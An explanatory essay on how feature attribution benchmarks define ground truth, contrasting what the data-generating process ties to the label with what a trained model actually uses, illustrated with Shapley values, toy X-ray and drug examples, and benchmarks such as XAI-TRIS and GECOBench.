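# Data-generating and model-reliance ground truth in feature attribution benchmarks

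## What attribution benchmarks test, and two meanings of "ground truth"

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by scoring how much each input feature mattered to it. The features might be the pixels of an image, the points of a time series, or the columns of a patient's record. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

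People want these scores mainly to check the model. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a radiologist would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on tissue she also considers cancerous. This check only works if the scores are right, but different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced it on COMPAS, a much-studied set of criminal-justice records. Benchmarks are supposed to settle which method is right, so they need known correct answers to compare the scores against.

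### What the scores measure

Some of the disagreement arises because methods compare the prediction with different starting points, so their scores can differ and still be correct. Koenen and Wright illustrate this with a rule they wrote, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_2$ averages 2. A method that starts from zero gives $X_2$ an average contribution of about 2, while one that starts from the average input gives $X_2$ a contribution of zero when it is at its average.

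The Shapley value is the best-known formal definition of a feature's contribution. It comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on cooperative games. Treat the features as players who join a game one at a time; a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

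Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $S$ is a group that joined before feature $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes first. The term $v(S)$ is the value function, the rule that says what the model's output is worth when only the features in $S$ are known. A model cannot run with half its inputs missing, so the value function has to fill in the rest, and there are two common ways to do it:

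- conditional (also called observational): $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$
- interventional (also called marginal): $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$

The conditional value function draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ from their distribution given the known ones. The interventional value function draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known values. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, adding feature $i$ to any group changes the interventional value by $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so every order of adding features gives the same attribution. The conditional version gives the same result when the features are independent, but the two can differ when features are correlated. A feature that the model does not use can then receive credit under the conditional version but not under the interventional one. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that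 estimate Shapley values, exists in both versions.

An attribution is faithful when it agrees with what the model does, whether or not the model is right. This property is also called fidelity or correctness. On real data nobody knows independently what the model does, so researchers often test faithfulness by masking the highly scored features and measuring how far the prediction moves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tried some of these tests on a dummy map that gave every pixel 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, two common metrics rated the dummy about as highly as genuine attribution methods. Such failures are one reason to use data for which the answer is known in advance.

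### The planted-feature recipe

A planted feature is one that a researcher adds to a dataset so that it predicts the label. Baer's (2026) software package *xaitimesynth* reduces the usual procedure for planting features to a few lines of code, and his worked example shows each stage.

1. Write a label rule. A time series belongs to class 0 if it contains a smooth bump and to class 1 if it contains a short burst of oscillation.
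2. Generate data from the rule. Each series has 100 time points of random noise, and the package adds the bump or the burst in a window that covers 30% of the series at a random position. It records the window as a mask, a list of ones inside and zeros outside.
3. Train a classifier on 200 such series and check its accuracy on fresh ones.
4. Run the attribution methods on the classifier, so that every time point in a test series gets a score.
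5. Compare the scores with the masks. One common measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window.

The mask records what the researcher did to the data, whereas the attribution describes the classifier. Comparing the two tests the attribution method only if the classifier has learned the rule. The recipe doesn't check this directly and uses the classifier's accuracy as a proxy. Papers usually leave the premise unstated, but Baer writes that if the simulated feature is the only thing in the data that separates the classes, and the model is accurate, then the model probably relies on that feature.

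He also notes that the premise can fail, because the generating code may leave some other difference between the classes and the model may learn that instead. Even a routine step like rescaling each series to unit variance can cause this, and Baer's example switches on a rescaling option of this kind. A bump and a burst have different variances, so rescaling the whole series shrinks the surrounding noise by different amounts in the two classes, which leaves a faint class signal outside the window. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) had already stated the premise in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. They wrote that this kind of test requires a reasonable assumption that the model learned the intended reasoning, and they advised reporting accuracy to support it.

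Accuracy can support only part of it, though. If the data are clean and nothing outside the mask carries information about the label, an accurate model must use something inside the mask, but it need not use everything there. Experiments must determine whether accurate models use the features that researchers plant for them.

### Two ground truths

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". The data-generating ground truth is the set of features that the data-generating process ties to the label. The model-reliance ground truth is the set of features that a trained model uses to produce its output, even if it has learned the wrong relationships. Models trained on the same dataset share one data-generating ground truth, but each has its own model-reliance ground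 truth.

Model-reliance ground truth is easy to get for a linear model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of using the model's own coefficients, so a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 on two features has the ground truth (0.7, 0.3), regardless of how the data were generated. A deep network has no equivalent list of coefficients.

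A feature can belong to both sets, to either one, or to neither:

| | The model uses the feature | The model does not use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The process ties it to the label** | A lesion, for a cancer detector that relies on lesions | A timestamp on every cancer image, for a detector that relies on lesions alone |
| **The process does not tie it to the label** | Age, for a model that uses it only to correct blood pressure | A column of random noise, for a linear model that gives it zero weight |

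In Haufe and colleagues' age example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of the reading that age accounts for. Age is then a suppressor, a feature that gives no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

The two ground truths agree in the lesion and noise cells, so a benchmark can use either one there. They disagree in the other two cells, where a faithful attribution omits the timestamp, which the model ignores, and highlights age, which the model uses. If the answer key is based on the generating process, omitting the timestamp is scored as a miss and highlighting age as a false alarm.

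### Three X-ray models and one timestamp

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical set of X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre has more cancer cases and stamps the time in the corner of its images, so the timestamp predicts the diagnosis.

In a cleaner version of their case, every cancer image has a visible lesion and a timestamp, and no other image has either. Let $\ell$ be 1 if an image has a lesion and 0 if not, and define $t$ the same way for the timestamp. Suppose three models output $\ell$, $t$ and $\tfrac12\ell+\tfrac12 t$. All three give 1 for every cancer image and 0 for every other image, so they are perfectly accurate, and no further test image from the same source could tell them apart.

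Now suppose that a benchmark's authors planted the timestamp and use its pixels as the mask $F$. They score an attribution $s$ by the share of its total that lands there, a measure that Zhou and colleagues write as

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels. Give each model a perfect attribution, one that divides the output of 1 on a cancer image exactly as the model's formula does.

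| Model relies on | Credit to lesion | Credit to timestamp | Score, timestamp mask | Score, mask of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Timestamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 1 |

The lesion model's attribution is fully correct but scores 0, and the lesion model is the only one of the three that a doctor would want. A perfect attribution method averages 0.5 across the three models, while a broken method that highlights the corner of the image whatever the model does would average 1.

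The narrow mask fails a faithful method. Widening it to cover the lesion as well brings all three scores up to 1, but it also gives a perfect score to an attribution that credits the timestamp when the model relies on the lesion. A hospital would want the benchmark to catch that mistake. The wider mask misses it even though it is the full data-generating ground truth of this dataset, since the timestamp and the lesion are both associated with the label.

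Whether a network learns the lesion model in practice depends on things other than the labels, such as how easy each sign is to detect, because the labels reward using the lesion and using the added mark equally. Domeniconi and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, with a small cross at the bottom of every tumour image, and write that the model will learn to classify by the cross. Zhou and colleagues make a safer claim. They write that the model could use the timestamp or could rely only on medical features, as doctors do, and that an attribution should highlight the timestamp only if the model uses it.

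### Benchmarks that take the rule as the answer

Some benchmarks create their answer key without using the trained model, so the key is the same for every model. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) uses a table of ones and zeros taken directly from the rules that generate its synthetic shopping data. For the target "Promo Spend", the table assigns one to household size, number of purchases and total spend, and zero to age, time per purchase and breakfast spend.

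Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, are more cautious. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T shape near the top left means one class and an L shape near the bottom right means the other. The important pixels are those of the tetrominoes, and in this task both positions count in every image, because an empty corner is as informative as a full one. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this definition rests on the data-generating process, but add that a model might use only some of these pixels, which one "must" consider "equally correct". One of their measures is therefore the share of importance that falls on tetromino pixels, which penalises a method for placing importance elsewhere but not for leaving out some of the tetromino pixels. In terms of the two-by-two table, a method is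 not penalised for omitting the ignored timestamp, but it is penalised for highlighting age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses both the dataset and the definition.

XAI-TRIS accepts classifiers with a test accuracy of 80% or more, so a classifier can mislabel up to one test image in five. These errors may come from background noise, or the classifier may have learned something other than the rule, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

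Domeniconi and colleagues make a claim about the model as well as the data. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy picture-book backgrounds and drew the backgrounds from the same distribution for every class. Their networks reached about 99% test accuracy, and from this they infer that what the networks use matches the mask, which covers the whole shape. The design makes the background useless for telling the classes apart, but it doesn't show that a network needs the whole shape, because a corner or two may be enough to rule out a circle. In that case, a faithful attribution could score poorly on their quality measure, cosine similarity with the mask. An attribution spread evenly over a quarter of the shape's pixels would score $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$, compared with 1 on the share-of-importance measure from XAI-TRIS.

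The gap between rule and model is easiest to see in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a benchmark for tabular data. Each dataset has 20 columns, most of them pure noise, and a formula that computes the label from the informative columns plus random error. The true attribution comes from this formula, not from the trained network. Katakam scores only test cases that the network classified correctly, because on the others it "may use different features to arrive at a wrong answer". Katakam therefore assumes that the network uses the right features whenever it classifies a case correctly.

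There is reason to doubt that here, because on the two non-linear tasks the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data, even though random error had made a fixed share of the labels wrong by the formula. A network that reproduces those wrong labels is not computing the formula everywhere, and it may well use the noise columns to single out individual training cases. In one of the two tasks, SHAP put 41% of its attribution on noise columns and Katakam's own method put 24%, which counts as a win for his method. His method filters out directions in which the network's gradients are weak. If the network makes slight use of the noise columns, some of SHAP's 41% is faithful and the filter removes it, but the benchmark cannot measure how much.

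Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights by hand in most of the tabular test models in *XAI-Units*, because a model trained on synthetic data is not guaranteed to follow the rule that generated the data. One network computes a weighted sum, and in another a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one. Since each of these models implements its rule directly, the data-generating and model-reliance ground truths are the same. However, the networks are small and each does one simple thing. A good score therefore shows that a method can recover a weighted sum or a cancellation, but it is weaker evidence about how the method performs on a network that learned its own way of doing the task.

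## The view that ground truth is what the trained model uses

Lee and colleagues set their models' weights by hand to make sure the models followed the label rule. A trained model may not follow the rule, and when it doesn't, benchmark designers must choose whether to judge attributions against the rule or against what the model uses. Many researchers choose the model, because an attribution should explain the model's output.

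### Features in the world and inputs to an algorithm

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this argument in causal terms in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs to an algorithm. A tumour causes a shadow on an X-ray, for example, but the pixel values cause the model's output, which is a number produced by the system and not a property of the patient.

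Usually the feature and the input agree, because the number in the age column is the patient's age. But an engineer can type a different number there. This changes the input without making the patient any younger and without touching the blood pressure column, so any change in the output comes from that one input. Janzing and colleagues define an input's effect by edits of this kind. They write it with the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable to a value as opposed to observing that it has that value:

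$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output and $T$ is the group of inputs that the engineer sets. The engineer leaves the remaining inputs $X_{\bar T}$ alone, so they keep their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is called the interventional value function because setting inputs is an intervention.

A researcher can find out how the age column affects a model's prediction knowing only one causal fact, that inputs cause outputs, which is true of any program. Finding out how age affects a disease requires knowing or guessing how age, blood pressure and the disease affect one another. Janzing and colleagues credit the underlying ideas to Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), whose *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* proposed a family of measures for how much each input influences a system's decisions.

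### A feature the function ignores gets zero

If importance is the effect of changing an input, then an input that never has an effect must have zero importance. This is the sensitivity axiom, also called the dummy axiom. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, state it for functions that do not mathematically depend on a variable: the attribution to that variable is always zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write out the condition. Feature $i$ is a dummy if, at every setting $z$ of the remaining inputs, replacing its value $a$ with any other value $b$ leaves the output unchanged:

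$$f(a,\,z)=f(b,\,z)$$

Neither the labels nor the data distribution appears in this formula. The X-ray model that outputs $\ell$ gives the same output whatever is in the corner of the image. The timestamp is therefore a dummy for that model and should get zero attribution, even though the timestamp predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

"Every setting" includes combinations that never occur. The view can therefore distinguish the three X-ray models, which agree on every image the hospital has but would disagree about an image with a lesion and no timestamp. It also leads to some odd results. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives an example in which $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the model is $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, and the target $Y$ is unrelated to either. On real data this model always outputs 0. Yet neither feature is a dummy, and for a case with $x_1=x_2=1$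 and features that average zero, the interventional Shapley values are $+1$ and $-1$. Someone who holds this view should probably accept that result, since the output would change if one column were corrupted. Someone who cares only about the inputs the model will actually receive could fairly reply that it uses neither feature.

The axiom also needs a converse, because a method could otherwise satisfy it by giving every feature zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this test. In the paper's example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x=0$.

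Methods can meet these requirements and still divide credit differently. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $(1,3)$, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". So "what the model uses" gives a firm answer for dummy features but a much less definite one for how to divide credit among the features that matter.

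### A wrong model still has a right explanation

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who distinguished the two ground truths, chose model reliance for their own benchmark. Their test cases include a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They get the ground truth by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes, which works equally well on a poor classifier. They therefore don't need an accuracy threshold like the 80% one in XAI-TRIS, which serves as evidence that the classifier follows the rule.

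Janzing and colleagues took a dataset of 561 smartphone motion features, picked four at random, and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and wrote that they were "not interested in the quality of the model", only in having one whose true attributions they could read off its coefficients. The interventional Shapley values were much closer to those attributions than the conditional ones were. This isn't strong evidence for their view, because the interventional formula for a linear model is the same one they used to define the ground truth. A defender of conditional Shapley values would reject that ground truth before looking at the results.

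Zhou and colleagues start from the same premise. They write that SHAP and LIME, which define attribution differently, would both produce "undeniably bad explanations" if they highlighted features that the model completely ignores. They also object to judging attributions by whether experts agree with them. A cancer model may rely on signals that no oncologist would choose, so agreement with medical knowledge shows only that an explanation is plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*AttributionLab*, 2023) add that an attribution may look unreasonable to people and still be faithful.

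People who hold this view disagree about what "use" means. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much a model relies on a variable for its predictive accuracy. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines this reliance as the change in the model's loss, its average error, when a new random draw replaces the feature. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a white border added to randomly chosen images. Suppose a model gives a higher score to every image with a border. The border affects individual outputs, so an attribution of the output should include it. But randomly redrawing which images have a border does not change the average error, so the model's reliance on the border for accuracy is zero. Zhou and colleagues accept that a prediction can depend on the border, but say that methods concerned with performance should leave it out. The effect on the output is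 what matters for explaining a single diagnosis.

### Shortcuts, contested decisions and spare inputs

Some practical jobs can't be done with the data-generating ground truth at all.

The most obvious use of attribution is finding a shortcut, a feature like the timestamp that predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. If engineers already suspect the timestamp, they can run the model on pairs of images with and without it and don't need an attribution method. But Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost all datasets nobody can anticipate every such artefact, which is why people inspect attributions. The timestamp predicts the label equally well for every model trained on those X-rays, so engineers can't learn from this whether their model uses it. If an attribution credits the timestamp when the model ignores it, they will try to repair a fault that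 isn't there.

Contesting a decision is similar. Datta and colleagues consider a system that helps a moving company hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so the records alone can't show whether the system discriminates by gender. To measure gender's influence on one applicant's result, they hold lifting ability fixed, vary the gender, and see whether the decision changes. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a mistake an auditor could make with conditional Shapley values. If a fairness rule forbids a feature and the model doesn't use it, the feature can still get a large attribution, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

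The company may be at fault even if gender's attribution is zero. If the system uses only lifting ability and sets the threshold higher than the job requires, it may reject many women. The attribution would then be correct, and the complaint would have to be about the lifting requirement.

The third job is pruning. If a model doesn't depend on an input, its owner can stop collecting that input without changing any prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. They used Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one of six blood serum measurements, so a clinic could run it without the other seven inputs. Conditional Shapley values gave all seven some credit, which would be a reason to keep paying for blood tests the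 model doesn't use. Pruning requires more than one explanation, because an input that gets zero credit for one patient may get some for another. In the $\min(x_1,x_2)$ example, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ no credit at $(1,3)$ and all the credit at $(3,1)$.

### Whether the model is right

This ground truth doesn't measure whether the model is right. If a model diagnoses cancer from timestamps, a perfectly faithful attribution will highlight the timestamp and get a perfect score, which may mislead a scientist who wants to know which features are associated with the disease. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* notes that a feature associated with the outcome can also get zero importance because a poorly fitted model missed the association.

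Holders of the view can accept all this and reply that the explanation and the model should be tested separately. Comparing the attribution with the model tests the explanation, and comparing the model with the data-generating process tests the model. Scoring the attribution directly against the data-generating process combines the two tests, so a poor score could be due to a bad explanation or a bad model.

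Suppose the label rule is $y=2x_1+x_2$, a third feature $x_3$ has no effect, and all three features are independent with mean zero. One model learns the rule. Another learns $2x_1+x_3$, perhaps because $x_3$ happened to correlate with $x_2$ in its training data. When every feature equals 1, the correct attribution is $(2,1,0)$ for the good model and $(2,0,1)$ for the bad one. Each error in the table is a sum of absolute differences.

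| Model | Attribution returned | Attribution against rule | Attribution against model | Model against rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+x_2$ | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2x_1+x_2$ | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_1+x_3$ | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $2x_1+x_3$ | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A benchmark that scores explanations against the data-generating rule assigns an error of 2 to both a false explanation of the good model and a true explanation of the bad one. It assigns no error to a false explanation that hides the bad model's mistake. A script that fitted its own regression to the labels, without using the model at all, would return $(2,1,0)$ every time and get a perfect score.

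Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem with photographs. A common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. This is correct if the network uses leaves to recognise butterflies and a mistake if it ignores them, but the test can't distinguish the two cases. They report that no empirical test they could think of could separate a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes this inability to identify the "source of error" as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods.

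Zhang and colleagues produced the problem in a trained network. They drew one image for each of two classes, with one shape in the centre and another near the edge, and trained the network until it classified both images correctly. It still got both right when shown only the edge shapes. When shown only the central shapes, it got one of two, which is chance. A faithful attribution to the edge shape would therefore be incomplete under an answer key covering both shapes. The dataset was tiny, and a central shape too weak to decide the class might still have shifted the score, so their conclusion that the network "completely ignored" the centre is slightly too strong. Zhou and colleagues found a larger case in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and took the background as the only correct answer. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained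 on the same data was highly accurate on the background alone, the animal alone, and both together.

The three X-ray models showed that test accuracy can't replace comparing the model with the rule, so both comparisons require finding out what the model relies on. For a deep network, this takes extra work, such as building the network by hand, as Zhang and colleagues later did, or removing parts of the input, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did.

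## The view that ground truth is what carries information about the label

A faithful attribution can still mislead a radiologist who takes every highlighted patch of tissue as a sign of cancer. Haufe and colleagues think this makes most attribution methods unfit for the purposes people use them for. They want the ground truth to come from the data.

### What people do with an attribution

The April 2026 version of their paper lists three uses. The first is diagnosis, which means looking for faults in a model or its training data. For example, a doctor sees that a flu prediction is based on sneezing and a headache and decides whether to trust it, or an engineer finds that an image classifier relies on a watermark. The second is scientific discovery. A disease may depend on a combination of genes that nobody has noticed, and researchers hope that a model has learned this dependence and that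 an attribution will identify the genes. The third is choosing an intervention, such as telling a rejected loan applicant to increase their salary or deciding which medication to change in intensive care.

Each time, the person draws a conclusion about the world from a fact about the model. Haufe and colleagues argue that this step assumes the highlighted features are associated with the label. If they aren't, a doctor who knows that a highlighted variable is unrelated to the disease may throw out a good model, a geneticist may spend months on the wrong gene, and a hospital may change something that has no effect on the patient.

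They also argue that nobody can interpret a model without knowing about its data. For example, a model could add two features with the same equal weights in two different situations. If the features are independent, each may supply its own information about the label, but if they are correlated, one may serve only to cancel noise in the other.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the assumption into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if, for every feature $X_j$ with importance score $e_j$ and label $Y$,

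$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". A feature is associated with the label if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the possible labels, or formally, if $p(x_j,y)\neq p(x_j)\,p(y)$ for some pair of values. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) contains an earlier version, in which all the associated features form one set and every highlighted feature must belong to it.

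The requirement is weak in some ways. It requires a highlighted feature to be associated with the label but doesn't require an associated feature to be highlighted, so a method that gives every feature zero satisfies it. The formula also doesn't include the model, so a program that ignores the model and ranks features by their correlation with the label satisfies it too. This is why Haufe and colleagues call the property "necessary, though not sufficient". Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, had called it a "tentative definition" of importance.

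### Being in the label rule and being associated with the label

Data-generating ground truth covers the features that the process "ties" to the label. "Ties" can mean either that a feature appears in the rule that produces the label or that it is statistically associated with the label. The two can differ, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose that $S$ measures how ill a patient is, with mean 0 and variance 1. Doctors give sicker patients more of a drug, though not perfectly consistently, so the dose is $D=\tfrac12 S+E$, where $E$ is independent of $S$ and has variance $\tfrac14$. The label is the patient's risk, $Y=S-D$. Each extra unit of the drug lowers the risk by one. But

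$$\operatorname{Cov}(D,Y)=\operatorname{Cov}(D,S)-\operatorname{Var}(D)=\tfrac12-\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac14\right)=0$$

If $S$ and $E$ are normally distributed, $D$ and $Y$ are independent. The drug works, but the dose alone gives no information about who is at risk, because sicker patients got higher doses. We can also add the patient's temperature, $T=S+{}$noise, which reflects the illness but doesn't affect the risk.

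| Feature | In the label rule | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Severity $S$ | Yes | ½ |
| Dose $D$ | Yes | 0 |
| Temperature $T$ | No | ½ |

A benchmark that bases its ground truth on the rule would count severity and dose as correct, while one that uses association would count severity and temperature.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues write that the equations behind the data would give a more fundamental definition of importance, but that these equations are hard to discover in practice, while anyone with labelled data can test for association. They think cases of cancellation are mostly irrelevant in practice. That seems fair for exact cancellation, since the dose example works only because the variance of $E$ is exactly ¼. But features can also enter a rule without being associated with the label when they matter only in combination, as with an exclusive-or label, and this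 takes no fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues allow for both meanings in XAI-TRIS, where a feature counts as important if it is associated with the label "or is associated to it by construction".

The opposite mismatch, which temperature illustrates, can arise whenever features are correlated. In the IMEX benchmark, the answer key gives age a zero for promotional spending because the rule does not use age. If older customers in that data had larger households, age would be associated with spending. Crediting age would then be an error under the key but allowed under the association property.

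Some benchmarks avoid the problem because they have no rule that computes the label from the features. The XAI-TRIS program picks the label at random and then draws the matching shape, so the pixels depend on the label. Association with the label is the natural way to define ground truth there.

### Benchmarks that score against the data on purpose

The association property gives benchmark designers a reason to take the ground truth from the data-generating process even if the model may not have learned the intended rule. They made the data, so they know which features are associated with the label, and importance given to any other feature violates the property whatever the model does. The property doesn't require a method to highlight associated features, so leaving some out should lower the method's score only slightly. In the X-ray example, the property supports using the wide mask that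 covers both the lesion and the timestamp, but not counting importance on the lesion as an error.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a simple benchmark of this kind from images of 8 by 8 pixels. Two blobs on the left side change with the label, and the rest of the image is some form of noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. One of their scores is the fraction of the most highly rated pixels that belong to the blobs, so leaving out some blob pixels has little effect on a method's score.

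XAI-TRIS extends the idea to neural networks and harder images. In some of its tasks, the tetrominoes appear at random positions and angles, and the backgrounds include real photographs. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), from the same line of work, adds artificial lesions to magnetic resonance images of the brain and tests whether attributions find them. It compares networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs with networks pre-trained on brain scans. With little further training on the lesion task, the networks pre-trained on photographs got worse explanation scores. Scores for individual images ranged from very good to very poor even when a network was accurate overall. As in any benchmark whose ground truth is defined without reference to the model, a poor score could result from a failure of either the attribution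 method or the network.

The text benchmark, *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), has the same ambiguity, which its designers discuss. It contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A model must classify each sentence by version. All the other words appear equally often in the three classes, so only the altered words are associated with the label, and the score is the share of attribution that falls on them.

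Wilming and colleagues tested versions of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. None of the attribution methods scored as well as a baseline that computes the covariance between each word and the label without using BERT. They expected this and use the baseline as a practical upper bound. The result is a real example of the effect in the previous section's regression script. A high score on GECOBench therefore shows that a method highlights words associated with the label, but it can't show that the method explains BERT.

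A low score is harder to interpret. Wilming and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap between the methods and the baseline. The methods may credit words that BERT uses only to cancel noise, or BERT may rely on gender stereotypes from its earlier training, such as a link between "kitchen" and women. They favour the stereotype explanation for part of the gap, because scores improved when they retrained BERT's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, while accuracy stayed about the same. That is decent evidence, though retraining could also have changed how well the methods work on BERT. But if BERT does rely on "kitchen", an attribution that highlights the word correctly describes BERT and loses points for it.

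### Do the three uses need the property?

The word "kitchen" is a problem for the claim that diagnosis needs the association property. An engineer checking BERT for stereotypes wants to see that word highlighted, but a method that had the property for the balanced sentences would give it zero and hide the fault. The property could instead be applied to the text BERT first learned from, where "kitchen" was associated with gender, but that wouldn't help with the model from the previous section that learned $2x_1+x_3$ when the true rule was $2x_1+x_2$. In that case, $x_3$ was associated with the label only by chance in the training sample, so a method with the association property can't give it credit, although the correct attribution does.

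As Haufe and colleagues could point out, the highlight doesn't tell the engineer whether $x_3$ is a fault or helps the model by cancelling noise. She can settle part of the question by testing whether $x_3$ is associated with the label, which takes only labelled data. With a faithful attribution and an association test, she knows both that the model uses the feature and that the feature carries no information about the label by itself. If the attribution method had removed every unassociated feature, she would not have thought to check. The separate test is harder for photographs, where the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one image and grass in the next. The property has this problem too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that objects of different classes can appear in the same places, which leaves individual pixels with nearly the same distribution in every class.

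Their argument is stronger for discovery. A geneticist mostly cares about the disease and uses the model to learn about it, so a highlighted gene that only helps the model correct another measurement is a bad lead. But in Haufe and colleagues' own example, the disease depends on a complex interaction between genes, and a gene can matter in an interaction without being associated with the disease by itself. The property would rule out highlighting that gene. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues list this as a limitation of testing one feature at a time. It isn't easy to fix, because a feature that cancels noise also becomes informative in combination with others, so a looser property that admitted the gene would probably admit that feature too.

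Association with the label is the wrong criterion for choosing interventions. In the drug example, a hospital should change the dose, even though dose is not associated with risk, and should not expect cooling the patient to help, even though temperature is. Haufe and colleagues make the second point themselves when they warn that treating a symptom may not affect the underlying condition. The hospital needs to know what causes the outcome. A loan applicant may care only about the bank's decision, in which case it is enough to know what changes the model's output. Haufe and colleagues accept that recommendations of this kind can be valid for the output.

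So the property is necessary for someone who reads a highlight to mean that the feature, by itself, carries information about the label. Many people probably read attributions that way, and they need either a method with the property or a clear warning. It doesn't follow that everyone who diagnoses models, looks for discoveries or chooses interventions needs it.

### What is left of the dispute

Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be "multiple distinct notions of explanation", each with its own notion of correctness. They write that a developer may want to find every feature the model uses so that she can prune the rest. In *GECOBench*, Wilming and colleagues call correctness with respect to the data "only one goal".

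The formal requirements of the two views also conflict less than they seem to. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for features the model ignores, and the association property requires it for features that aren't associated with the label. A method could satisfy both by highlighting only features that the model uses and that are associated with the label, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map in this way. The conflict comes from the converse of the dummy axiom, which requires credit for a feature when changing it alone changes the prediction. If a model uses age only to correct a blood pressure reading, and age isn't associated with the label, the converse requires credit for age because changing it changes the prediction, but the association property forbids it.

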